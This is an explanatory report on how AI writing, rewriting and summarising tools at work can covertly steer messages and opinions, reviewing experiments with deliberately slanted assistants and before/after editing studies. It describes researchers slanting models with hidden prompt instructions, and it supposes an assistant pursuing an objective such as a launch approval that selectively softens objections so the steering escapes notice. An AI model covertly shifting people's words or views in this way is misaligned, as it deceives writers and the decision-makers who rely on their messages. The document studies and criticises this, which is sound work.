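# Hidden steering by AI systems that write, edit and summarise messages at work

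## How AI systems come between colleagues, and what counts as hidden steering

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system writes, changes, summarises or relays part of what they say. At work it happens mostly inside ordinary office software, where a mail program offers to redraft a message, a chat program summarises a discussion, or a meeting program writes the minutes. The mediator is the AI system between sender and recipient. Steering is a consistent push on messages or decisions in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. It is hidden when the people it affects do not know that it exists or do not know its direction.

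In an invented but ordinary case, a manager emails a project team to ask whether it can commit to a launch in March. The mail program offers an engineer three short replies, all some form of yes. She ignores them and types, "I don't think we should commit to March. The supplier missed two of its last three deliveries and we have no second source." This looks blunt to her, so she asks the rewriting tool for a more constructive tone and gets, "Happy to support the March launch! It may be worth keeping an eye on supplier timelines." She is in a hurry and the new version still mentions the supplier, so she sends it.

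Two days later, a member of the committee that approves launches opens the thread and finds a summary at the top: "Team supports March launch; supplier timelines to be monitored." Another member asks the chat assistant whether anyone objected, and it answers that the thread contains no objections. At the meeting, an AI facilitator (a system that takes part in a group discussion by summarising it or by questioning or prompting members) keeps the notes and lists the March date under "decisions" rather than "open questions".

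The engineer advised against committing. The rewrite removed that advice and the evidence for it, and the summary removed her name. Nobody lied, and a busy person would accept each edit. The AI had five chances to change the message, and they differ in who could have noticed.

| Where the AI acts | What it does | Who can compare before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Offers words before the writer has chosen any | Nobody, since there is no earlier version |
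| Rewriting | Changes the tone, length or wording of a draft | The writer, until she sends it |
| Summarising | Puts a few lines in place of many messages | The reader, by opening the thread; the writers seldom see the summary |
| Relaying | Carries a person's point to others in the AI's words | The person who made the point, if the relayed version reaches her |
| Facilitating | Prompts a group and records what it discussed | The people who were present |

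### The 2020 definition and the four group patterns

*AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which "an intelligent agent operates on behalf of a communicator" by changing, adding to or generating messages to achieve communication goals. This is the usual academic definition, and it predates ChatGPT. The paper counts any computational system that acts on its inputs to get the best expected outcome as "intelligent", so the definition covers autocorrect as well as large language models.

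They also proposed dimensions along which such systems vary: how much the AI changes, in which medium, how far it acts without the sender's supervision, whether it works for the sender or the receiver, and what they call the optimization goal. This goal is the effect the AI tunes a message to achieve, such as making the sender appear trustworthy or dominant. The goal and the degree of supervision matter most for steering. A writer who is offered three replies still chooses what to send, but loses that choice when the assistant conducts the exchange alone.

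Hancock and colleagues left out conversations with a bot that represents nobody, and algorithms that rank and filter, such as news feeds and email filters. It made sense to leave out email filters to keep the research field manageable, but the exclusion suits today's offices poorly, because a doubt that software has sorted into the low-priority pile is about as lost as one that a summary drops. The phrase "on behalf of a communicator" also fits a meeting facilitator poorly, because a facilitator acts for the whole group, or perhaps for whoever configured it. The broader definition at the start of this section covers facilitators too.

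For groups there is a finer classification. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, use four patterns that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, had drawn a year earlier:

- A person asks an AI for content and relays it to the group.
- A person consults an AI and chooses which parts of its output to share.
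- The AI reformulates a person's message before the group sees it.
- The AI deals with the members directly, collecting what they say and passing it among them.

Lee and colleagues observe that these patterns distribute power and authorship differently. When a person relays or selects AI output, they read it before the group does and can throw it away. When the AI reformulates or facilitates, this check may be missing. In the system they designed, a dissenting member writes privately to the AI, which paraphrases the dissent and posts it to the group as its own view.

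Office tools do not fit neatly into the scheme. Rewriting tools and thread summarisers both reformulate messages, but only the rewriting tool returns its version to the writer for approval. The engineer whose message was summarised never sees the line that the committee read.

### What the assistants do, and how many people use them

The vendors describe all five kinds of intervention as ordinary product features. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in Outlook* (2026), the assistant gives each incoming email a high, normal or low priority with a reason, extracts the key points of a thread, writes full-length drafts from a prompt, and coaches the writer on tone, sentiment and clarity. One button applies all of the coaching suggestions. A Microsoft training page also lists "reader sentiment", meaning how the recipient is likely to take the message, among the things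 a writer can adjust before sending.

Microsoft says the Facilitator agent in Teams, its meeting and chat program, writes shared notes during a meeting, summarises key decisions and open questions, and answers questions in the meeting chat. If it finds no agenda, it prompts participants to define goals. Microsoft also recommends using it to "pressure-test the main points" of a meeting, which is closer to taking part in the discussion than to taking notes.

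Google lists much the same features for Gmail, including an AI Inbox that picks out top priorities, a drafting tool, suggested replies, and a summary that appears when the reader opens a long thread. The reader does not have to ask for this summary. When summary cards arrived in Gmail, Google (2025) distinguished them from summaries that the user triggers. Google says its Proofread feature suggests rewording for brevity, active voice, sentence structure and word choice. Even a neutral-sounding edit for brevity can remove the reasons for an objection, which are often its longest part.

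The AI in the workplace chat program Slack works more on the reader's side. Slack offers conversation summaries, recaps and notes of voice calls, and promotes functions that explain complex messages and summarise colleagues' profiles. A reader may therefore get an AI's account of what a colleague meant as well as what she wrote. Stanford University IT warns its users that Slack's AI may omit important details or misread tone, and tells them to check the cited messages before making critical decisions. Feature lists show what the software is for, but experiments and records of real use are needed to establish how much it changes meaning in practice.

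Many US employees use AI at work, but most don't use it daily. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 16% used AI in their role daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In 2023, 21% used it at least a few times a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which cites the same polling series. Daily use is higher in technology (44%) and finance (29%).

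Writing is the most common use of AI at work. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that 51% of AI users wrote or edited with it in the second quarter of the year. Since 52% of employees used AI at all in that quarter, a little over a quarter of US employees used it for at least some of their writing.

These surveys count people who know that they use AI. They miss colleagues who never use an assistant but read AI-assisted messages, so more people must be exposed to AI than use it, though the surveys can't show how many more. One in five employees told Kemp they did not know whether their organization had integrated AI tools. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a November survey in which frequent users said they spent less time writing, while most reported no change in collaboration. One would expect this result if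 AI mediation did not affect working relations, but also if it changed them in ways that were hard to notice.

### Distortion, direction and objective

A person who discovers that an AI assistant softened a message may ask whether it is manipulating people. The softening could come from an accident of training, an instruction, or the system working towards a result. Each cause requires different evidence to identify it and a different remedy.

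Distortion is a systematic difference between how a writer comes across with AI help and without it. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023) argues that smart replies, the short ready-made answers under an email, can influence people at work without the developer intending it. Wenker recounts that early versions of Google's Smart Reply suggested "I love you" more often than anything else. The model had no information about whether the recipient was a boss or a sibling. Google then filtered out emotional statements, which skewed the suggestions towards generic replies. Wenker is cautious about calling positive suggestions biased, because people's own email may be mostly positive and nobody knows what the right level is. Distortion should be judged against what the writer would have sent unaided.

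A researcher's anecdote in *Polished yet impersonal* (2025), a blog post from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, shows how easily an AI-written email can misrepresent its sender's attitude. A man who had volunteered for an interview sent enthusiastic emails but seemed bored in person. It turned out that he had given ChatGPT bullet points and asked only for a friendly email, but the wording it produced also made him seem keen.

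Distortion matters most for a group when the messages shift in the same direction. Suppose we score the stance of each message from −3 (firmly against a proposal) to +3 (firmly for it), before and after AI editing. The average change is the directional bias. An editor that raises half the scores by a point and lowers the other half by a point has changed every message, but its directional bias is zero. If it instead raised every score by half a point, the change would be hard to notice in any single email, but everything the committee reads would be shifted in favour of the proposal.

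**A direction set by the operator.** The operator is the employer or vendor that configures the assistant and writes its standing instructions, called the system prompt, which users usually don't see. A single instruction to keep messages positive and solution-oriented could have produced the engineer's rewrite. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, built a message-suggestion tool in two versions that show how much the operator can control. The designers, rather than the users, chose whether the prompt centred suggestions on the user's own stance or brought in the views of the rest of the group.

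Such a direction can be harmless, and users can be told about it. For customers who have Microsoft's sales add-on, Copilot in Outlook takes a sales focus by default when an email has external recipients, and Microsoft puts the setting in a visible menu. Hancock and colleagues discuss Just Not Sorry, a browser extension that flags phrases like "sorry" and "I think" to help people, particularly women, write more assertively. The extension steers its users, but they know how when they install it. An operator may also shift decisions by choosing a tone without considering its effect on them.

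An **objective** is an outcome that a system was instructed or trained to bring about, even if nobody intended the training to have that effect. "Get the March launch approved" is an objective, whereas "Write politely" is a rule about text. A system pursuing the launch approval can vary its means. It could soften the engineer's objection, leave a supporter's email unchanged, and put the supplier problem last in the summary. A fixed rule tends to change similar messages in similar ways, but a system pursuing an objective might change only the few messages that could affect the result, which would make the steering much harder to find by reading samples. A finding that AI editing makes email warmer is therefore evidence of distortion, but it leaves open whether any assistant would work towards an outcome such as an approval.

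Steering can be hidden even when people know that an AI took part. The engineer knew she had used a rewriting tool, but not whether it softened everyone's objections or whether someone had told it to. A label reading "written with AI" discloses only that a system was used. Hancock and colleagues asked in 2020 whether this disclosure is enough, or whether people should also learn what the system optimises for.

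### What is particular to organizations

Much of the research in this field puts strangers into an online discussion of politics, where no participant has authority over another. In a firm, the junior person has reasons to accept a softer wording that are unrelated to its accuracy. Software makers saw early that people wanted help writing to their superiors. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2018 product that advised users on the right tone for emailing their boss. Lee and Lee argue that designers should treat unequal power as a primary variable rather than as background. They add that organizations may use tools meant to support dissent in ways that serve the majority instead, which is plausible because management buys the tools.

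Employees also do not choose these tools as freely as a private user chooses an app. When Copilot's drafting and rewriting moved into Outlook's compose window in the summer of 2026, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it would be on by default for licensed users and that they did not need to do anything. Google (2026) also turned Proofread on by default; users can turn it off, but administrators cannot control it. Slack, by contrast, lets owners and administrators decide which AI features members may use. According to Microsoft, only organizers and presenters can turn Facilitator on or off in a Teams meeting, so an ordinary attendee who dislikes how it records her objections has to ask someone more senior.

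People have always softened bad news, but each in their own way, and readers learn to correct for it. They learn, for example, that a particular colleague writes "worth keeping an eye on" to mean no. When everyone writes through an assistant with the same configuration, the individual habits that readers relied on start to disappear, and any bias the assistant has affects all the messages. If the same assistant also writes the summary and the minutes, the bias can enter three times. Hancock and colleagues predicted a related effect on vocabulary: if an AI draws its suggestions from an organization's existing language, members will reuse the organization's concepts even more than they already do.

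Finally, the people who approve a budget or a launch were often not in the conversation, so they rely on threads, minutes and status reports. Microsoft now suggests having an agent draft the status reports from a team's channel. Documents written by AI leave out whatever the software cannot read. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Teams Is Getting 5 Major AI Upgrades in 2026* notes that Copilot's chat summaries go back 30 days by default and do not cover files shared in the thread, so a summary would omit a spreadsheet of late deliveries.

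Organizations have safeguards that an experiment with strangers lacks. Colleagues can phone one another, any participant can correct Facilitator's notes, and readers can usually open the full thread from its summary. But opening the thread would not have helped readers much in finding the engineer's doubt, because she had replaced her own two sentences before sending the message, and the thread holds only the version she sent.

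## Experiments on people who write with AI suggestions

When an assistant suggests words before the writer has chosen any, there is no earlier draft to compare with the final one. Researchers instead randomly assign people to write with or without an assistant, so any difference between the groups' texts, apart from chance, comes from the assistant. If the researchers also choose which view the assistant favours, they can test whether the texts favour it too and whether the writers' opinions shift towards it.

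### The 2023 experiment on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in reply to the question "Is Social Media Good for Society?" on an imitation Reddit page. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that used GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, to suggest a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. They could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another, or carry on typing. About half of these people got suggestions arguing that social media is good for society, and the others got suggestions arguing that it is bad.

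To slant the suggestions, the software put a hidden instruction before each writer's draft, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad), and removed it before showing the suggestion. When people argued hard for the opposite view, the model's suggestions still supported the writer's view, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. They also tried retraining the model to express the intended opinion, but that worked less consistently. An operator could do much the same with a line or two in a system prompt.

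A separate group of 500 judges rated the posts sentence by sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. Compared with them, people with the favourable assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On a scale from −1 to +1, each assistant moved the average sentence score by about 0.29, which is half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how far people's scores spread around their average).

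Paid participants may have accepted suggestions to finish faster. This explains part of the effect, since people who finished in under 160 seconds moved most (0.38), but those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.20. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and the model wrote only 11.5% of sentences in full.

The writers' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, against 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, less than half the shift in the texts. This difference matters for group decisions because a committee reads its members' messages and has no access to their opinions. An engineer could still believe that March is too early but send a message that leans towards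 March.

### The 2026 experiments and the warnings that failed

Jakesch and colleagues had tested only one topic, chosen partly because it was not too controversial. They had also not measured opinions beforehand, for fear of committing people to a position. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues addressed both weaknesses in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting data.

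In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes three groups. One wrote alone. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, slanted in favour of testing, as they typed. The third read the AI's arguments as a list and then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then took a survey in which the question about testing was hidden among unrelated ones. Answers ran from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. On this scale, people who had written with the slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone.

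The list shifted people's views less than the suggestions did. This counts against the simplest explanation, that people read some good arguments for testing and changed their minds, but doesn't rule it out. A list appears once, before the writing starts, while suggestions keep arriving and fit the sentence being written, so repetition and timing could explain some of the difference. Williams-Ceci and colleagues seem to have become more careful on this point. In the preprint, they attributed part of the influence to people including the AI's viewpoints in their own writing. In the published abstract, which beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reproduces, they conclude only that easier access to the slanted information does not fully explain the influence.

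Roughly 30% of the people offered suggestions accepted none of them, and Dolan reports that their opinions shifted as well. Williams-Ceci told Dolan only that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". That could describe an average across everyone offered suggestions, which would be weaker evidence than a shift measured only among those who accepted none. Those people also chose not to accept suggestions, so they may differ from the control group in other ways, such as confidence in their own writing. If the finding holds, a firm that measures the assistant's influence by how often staff accept its suggestions would underestimate it.

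For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some of them got suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In one example, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant's suggested continuation was that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while people who wrote alone did not.

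Some participants were told before they started that the assistant was biased, and others were told straight after writing. Neither warning reduced the shift. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," said Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work, because similar ones help against misinformation, and now wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion. The 1,097 participants were split into several groups, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Even so, an employer should not rely on a general notice that "AI may be biased" to protect a discussion. Other kinds of label may work better.

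### How suggestions replace the writer's own ideas

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the psychological mechanism, and named three candidates. People may change their opinion to match what they have just written because they find the mismatch uncomfortable. They may infer their opinion from their own text, as a stranger would. Or one side's arguments may come to mind more easily because they have just been thinking about them. All three explanations start from text that a person has already written or considered, so they don't explain how the AI's ideas got into it.

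For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an AI assistant that made slanted suggestions, then interviewed them immediately afterwards. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking at that moment.

In the standard psychological account, a writer given a question first recalls relevant experiences and knowledge, then turns them into sentences. Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions interrupt this process early. They appear during the pause when the writer would have been thinking, and they are hard to ignore because they are right at the cursor. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant recalled. "I'm reading the sentence."

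The writer then only has to decide whether she agrees with the sentence in front of her, which is easier than working out what she thinks about the subject. Several interviewees accepted text merely because it didn't contradict them or because they admired the prose. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and began pressing tab before reading to the end of the sentence.

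Finally, the writer makes the idea her own by changing a word, adding an example from her life and explaining why she agrees. These edits usually leave the framing unchanged. Some people who rejected a suggestion were still influenced by it, because they went on to argue against it and so wrote about the AI's topic. Bhat and colleagues call the whole process reactive writing.

Suppose a colleague writing about the March launch types "The main thing to consider is" and pauses. The assistant offers "that our competitors are planning a spring release". This is true, so she accepts it and adds what she heard from a customer last week. Everything she has written is true and sincere, but her message is now about competitors, although she also knew about the late deliveries.

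Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern in logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The topics people wrote about tended to match those their assistant suggested. For example, 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions were about addiction and distraction, and the topic took up 14.5% of the text its users produced. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds (3.97) of mentioning it. When the analysis counted only words that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high.

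These odds probably overstate the assistant's effect. The model continued whatever the writer had begun, so a person who was already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues say the work is "not strictly causal". The difference in topics between the two assistants' users is stronger evidence, because the assistants were assigned at random. The logs come from the 2023 experiment, so this is a closer analysis of the same people rather than a replication.

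Writers took about 31% of their text from the AI but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Bhat and colleagues estimate that the writers spent at least 37 to 42 seconds of a four-minute task judging suggestions.

### Requests, refusals and replies at work

A few experiments have used workplace messages. They vary the style of the suggestions more than the position the suggestions take, so they are closer to the engineer's request for a more constructive tone than to an assistant that argues for the launch.

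Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication*, had 738 US adults write an imaginary email asking their manager for a promotion. Some wrote alone, and the others got GPT-4 suggestions written in either a self-assured or a hesitant style. People with an assistant wrote emails about two thirds longer and finished about a minute sooner. Those with the self-assured assistant took more of their text from it than those with the hesitant one (55% against 45%), but fewer of them reported a lot of control over the writing process (about 48% against about 61%).

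The researchers had expected assertive suggestions to suit men better, but they found no gender difference in how much people relied on the assistant or how well they thought it suited them. They did not ask any managers to judge the emails, so it is unknown whether the more assertive wording would have helped anyone get promoted. Participants could sense that something had changed in how they wrote, which is surprising given the political experiments. Perhaps people notice more readily when suggestions change their tone than when they change their argument.

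AI assistants at work now often write the whole message. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested complete drafts on 175 full-time employees, 86 in Japan and 89 in the United States. Each employee wrote three emails to a boss, one without help, one with a direct draft available and one with a deferential draft available. In the emails, they asked a favour, disagreed with the boss or refused a task. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words.

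Americans who started from the deferential draft used 4.9 more of these markers per 100 words than when they wrote alone. Japanese employees who started from the direct draft used 3.7 fewer. When the draft already matched the national habit, emails barely changed. Much of this is to be expected, because on average more than 85% of the words in the final emails came from the AI. If everyone's email ends up close to the same draft, the people whose usual writing differs most from that draft must change the most.

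The disagreement task comes close to the engineer's situation. One American, writing alone, told the boss, "I think we need to stick to our basics and revert changes." Another, who had the deferential draft, apologised for the inconvenience and asked whether the boss could reconsider the timing and procedure. Both were objecting, but a busy manager could easily read the second message as a question about scheduling. Sakai and colleagues measured only style, not whether a boss would have read the objection as weaker. They also picked the most sharply contrasting drafts they could generate, and they analysed only people who had asked for a draft both times. This excluded over a third of the Americans, some of whom said they preferred to write what they really felt.

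In July 2022, Wenker tested smart replies, an older and cruder technology, by having 346 employees of two German companies answer twelve emails adapted from a sales manager's inbox. Some were offered replies written by people and others AI-generated ones, and everyone could type an answer instead. The AI-generated replies were more positive on average than the human-written ones (0.55 against 0.36 on a scale from −1 to +1), and the employees who were offered them gave more positive answers (0.58 against 0.47). Employees picked a ready-made reply more than four times in five, so the tone of their answers depended largely on the replies they were offered.

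Another group saw the AI's suggested replies and had only a few seconds for each email. Their answers were more positive still (0.64), although they accepted fewer suggestions. When an email asked two questions and the suggestions didn't fit, nearly half of them typed their own answer, so time pressure did not make them accept suggestions indiscriminately. Wenker had no group without suggestions, so the experiment compares two sets of suggestions and can't show how the answers written with either differ from unaided email. The companies' works councils also refused questions that might bear on personal performance, so the experiment couldn't test whether employees had become careless.

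Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, studied how one person's use of AI suggestions affects the person they are writing to. They paired strangers to discuss a policy issue by chat, 219 pairs in one experiment and 291 in another. The more a person used Google's smart replies, the more cooperative their partner found them, and the more positive the partner's own messages became. The positive tone therefore spread to text that no AI had suggested, although the statistical evidence for this is modest. People who suspected their partner of using smart replies rated the partner worse, whether or not they were right.

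In the second experiment, suggested replies chosen for their negative tone made conversations more negative than Google's standard suggestions did. The standard suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than offering none. The differences nearly disappeared once the researchers removed the ready-made messages from the transcripts, so seeing suggestions had little effect by itself. This does not necessarily conflict with the report that opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. Hohenstein and colleagues measured the mood of messages, not opinions, and a reply of a few words contains no argument to think about.

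### What people noticed

In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of the people who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Science News reports that in the later experiments about three quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". In the case of the launch, this pattern would mean that the people most likely to notice a tilt towards March are those who oppose March, and colleagues can easily attribute their complaint to that opposition.

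These figures depend on how the questions were worded. Jakesch and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that the suggestions "were reasonable and balanced". A person who found them reasonable but one-sided could not answer that accurately, and survey participants tend to agree with statements. Asking which side the assistant favoured would have been a stricter test. The question about influence had a similar flaw, since the researchers asked whether the assistant "inspired or changed" the writer's thinking and argument. Between 20% and 34% said that it had.

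In interviews where Bhat and colleagues' participants reviewed their writing sessions, one called the suggestions "skewed in its agenda". Another saw that the text had drifted from a neutral starting point, but was fine with that because it would have been easy to change. So "did not notice" covers both people who missed the slant altogether and people who saw it but felt it was harmless because they could edit the text.

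### From essays to project decisions

The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong slant. In the 2023 experiment, judges found that 86% of the full sentences suggested supported the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know whether somebody could abuse such a tool. A strong slant suits that question, but the results are little guide to the effects of a weak one. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that assistants nobody slanted can also make writers seem more politically extreme, but the size of the effect in the experiments with slanted assistants can't be assumed to apply to them.

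The essay topics were mostly public controversies, and the participants had no stake in what they wrote. An engineer who has tracked late deliveries for months should be harder to sway, because she knows her subject better than most people know the case for standardised testing and will have to live with the result. But many people in a project thread have no firm view of the launch date, and they should be the easiest to sway if people do infer their opinions from what they write. No experiment described here gave employees a slanted assistant for a decision that their own team had to make.

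The evidence is also less independent than one might expect from the number of papers. Naaman is a co-author of the two opinion studies, *Reactive Writers*, the promotion study and the 2023 smart-reply study. The promotion study also reused software from this line of research. Wenker worked separately from this group, as did Sakai and colleagues, but they studied tone and style rather than opinions. A replication of the opinion shift by an unconnected group would strengthen the evidence more than a study of another topic by the same group.

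Nobody knows how long the shift in opinion lasts. Participants answered the surveys soon after writing, and Dolan notes that the effect might fade over weeks or build up with repeated use. Even a brief shift could affect a launch decision due in two days. The shift in the text could influence the committee even if the engineer's opinion soon shifted back, because the committee reads the message as the engineer sent it.

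## Comparisons of messages before and after AI editing

The assistants in the opinion experiments argued for one side because researchers had instructed them to. Most office assistants have no such instruction, and the people who use them want a clearer email. To find out how ordinary models change a text, researchers take something a person wrote alone, have a model produce a version for the same person, and compare the two. Some researchers ask readers for their impressions of each version, while others measure differences in wording.

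### How readers saw the same writers with and without AI

The largest comparison of this kind is *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, by Paul Röttger and three colleagues. They collected political opinions from 2,939 writers and had 11,091 other people rate the texts. All participants were adults in the UK.

In the main study, 1,501 writers each considered three political proposals from a pool of 100, such as compulsory Covid vaccination. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100, gave at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A model (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o) then wrote a paragraph for them, using only the rating, only the bullet points or only the full paragraph. Writers could edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Finally, they chose the version they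 would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually by a few words. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, because they had already written a paragraph themselves. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than their own words did.

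The readers were not told that AI might be involved. Each rated ten paragraphs on 29 dimensions, covering political opinion, writing quality, personality, emotions and demographics. Röttger and colleagues then compared the two paragraphs from each writer. They kept any edits, and left out cases where the writer preferred her own version, since she would presumably not have sent the other one. Some of the average shifts, in points on a 100-point scale, were:

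| How the text or writer came across | Shift with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were richer and better educated, and the odds that they seemed to be native English speakers were about four times as high. In an international firm, that could get a colleague with weak English a fairer hearing. The three models shifted impressions by almost the same amount on average, and no two shifted any impression significantly in opposite directions, so changing vendors would probably not have prevented these shifts.

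When AI editing makes people seem more extreme, supporters of the March launch look keener and opponents look more opposed, so the effect has no directional bias in itself. But in a team where three quarters lean towards March, it would push the average apparent view towards March.

The AI changed impressions less when the writer gave it more to work with. Across the 20 dimensions with a 100-point scale, impressions moved by about 10 points on average when the model had only a rating or bullet points. When it had the full paragraph, they moved by 6.0 points if it was told to "improve" the text and 4.8 if it was told to "rewrite" it. The figures in the table average over all of these conditions, so they overstate the change for someone who only wants a finished draft polished.

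The AI versions also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 dimensions. Writers who seemed unusually unconfident in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed very confident gained fewer than 3. Some of that contrast may be noise, since a paragraph that gets a very low score from about ten readers probably got it partly by chance, and another version would score higher anyway. But chance doesn't explain why the overall spread in apparent confidence also narrowed.

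### Which changes writers wanted

Some of these shifts could be called help rather than distortion, because people use writing tools to come across better than their drafts do. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to rate how acceptable each kind of change was, from 0 to 100. Writers were happy to seem clearer, more informative or more relevant, with average scores between 72 and 81, and the changes they accepted most readily tended to be the largest. They generally disliked the idea of AI altering how others saw their political opinions, emotions or background, and seeming more extreme scored only 35. Most writers still chose the AI's version, although it made all of these changes.

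AI editing could be defended on the grounds that the writers' own paragraphs undersold what they really thought and the AI's came closer. This defence works for clarity, which writers wanted and got, but not for readers' impressions of the writers, which AI assistance made less accurate. Röttger and colleagues could check this because the writers had answered some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, such as how confident they were.

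Wanted and unwanted changes often come in the same edit. As an illustration, suppose a warehouse manager drafts this message to the launch team:

> I might be missing something, but returns aren't ready. We ran 40 test orders and 9 got stuck. I'd rather we waited until that's fixed, even if it means missing March.

She asks for something clearer and more professional, and gets:

> Our returns process needs further refinement before launch. In testing, 9 of 40 orders encountered delays. I recommend that we prioritise resolving this so that we can launch with confidence in March.

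She is probably glad to lose "I might be missing something", which made her sound unsure of a problem she had measured. "Encountered delays" is worse than "got stuck", because it suggests that the orders eventually went through. The last sentence turns a request to wait into a plan for March. On the stance scale from −3 to +3, her draft was about −2 and the new version is about +1. Both of her numbers are still there, so a quick check would find nothing missing. This invented edit is much more drastic than the average shift in the UK study, and she could repair it by restoring one sentence if she noticed the change.

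To test whether warnings would make writers notice more, Röttger and colleagues gave 669 new writers the same task. Most of them had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing a version. Some read that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, some read that it tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, and some read about all four effects. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8% of them to their own. None of the pop-ups reliably changed either figure.

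Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the writers' choices. That goes too far, because a writer can't learn from a warning about what AI tends to do whether it has happened to her own paragraph, and she can't read her text as a stranger would. Fewer than 200 writers received each warning, so the study could also have missed a small benefit. Still, general warnings have now failed twice, here and in the 2026 experiments with slanted suggestions.

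### An instruction that failed and a filter that worked

If warning people doesn't help, an operator could try to change the model's behaviour. In a further study with 769 writers, Röttger and colleagues studied the shift towards extreme opinions and had the models work only from bullet points, where that shift was largest. Without any intervention, the AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

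The researchers first added a 113-word instruction to the prompt, telling the model that AI writing help makes people's opinions look more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking it not to distort the writer's stance. With the instruction, the shift was 6.2 points, and the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. An administrator who adds "preserve the writer's position" to a system prompt therefore can't assume it works.

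The other method used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models, which score text. One predicted how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph. The other used a writer's bullet points to predict how extreme readers would find the paragraph she wrote herself. The assistant generated several paragraphs, and the software picked the one whose predicted score was closest to the score predicted for the writer's own paragraph, penalising scores above that target more than scores below it. This cut the shift by more than half, to 3.4 points.

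With the filter, writers preferred the AI's version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The filter also removed about a quarter of the gains in apparent confidence and clarity, because readers tend to see clear, confident writers as more extreme. Röttger and colleagues point out that this gives developers little reason to build less distorting assistants. Employers have different interests from vendors, and a company that relies on honest objections might accept a less popular assistant if it preserved the meaning of staff messages to the committee. Somebody would first have to collect ratings of workplace messages to train such a filter.

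### Trust and persuasion

In their last two studies, Röttger and colleagues tested whether the shifts affected what readers did. In the first, 802 readers played a game in which they could give some of a 20p stake to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so a larger gift meant more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.6p more on average than writers without assistance. The difference was 2.5p when the AI had changed readers' impressions a lot and 0.6p when it had changed them little.

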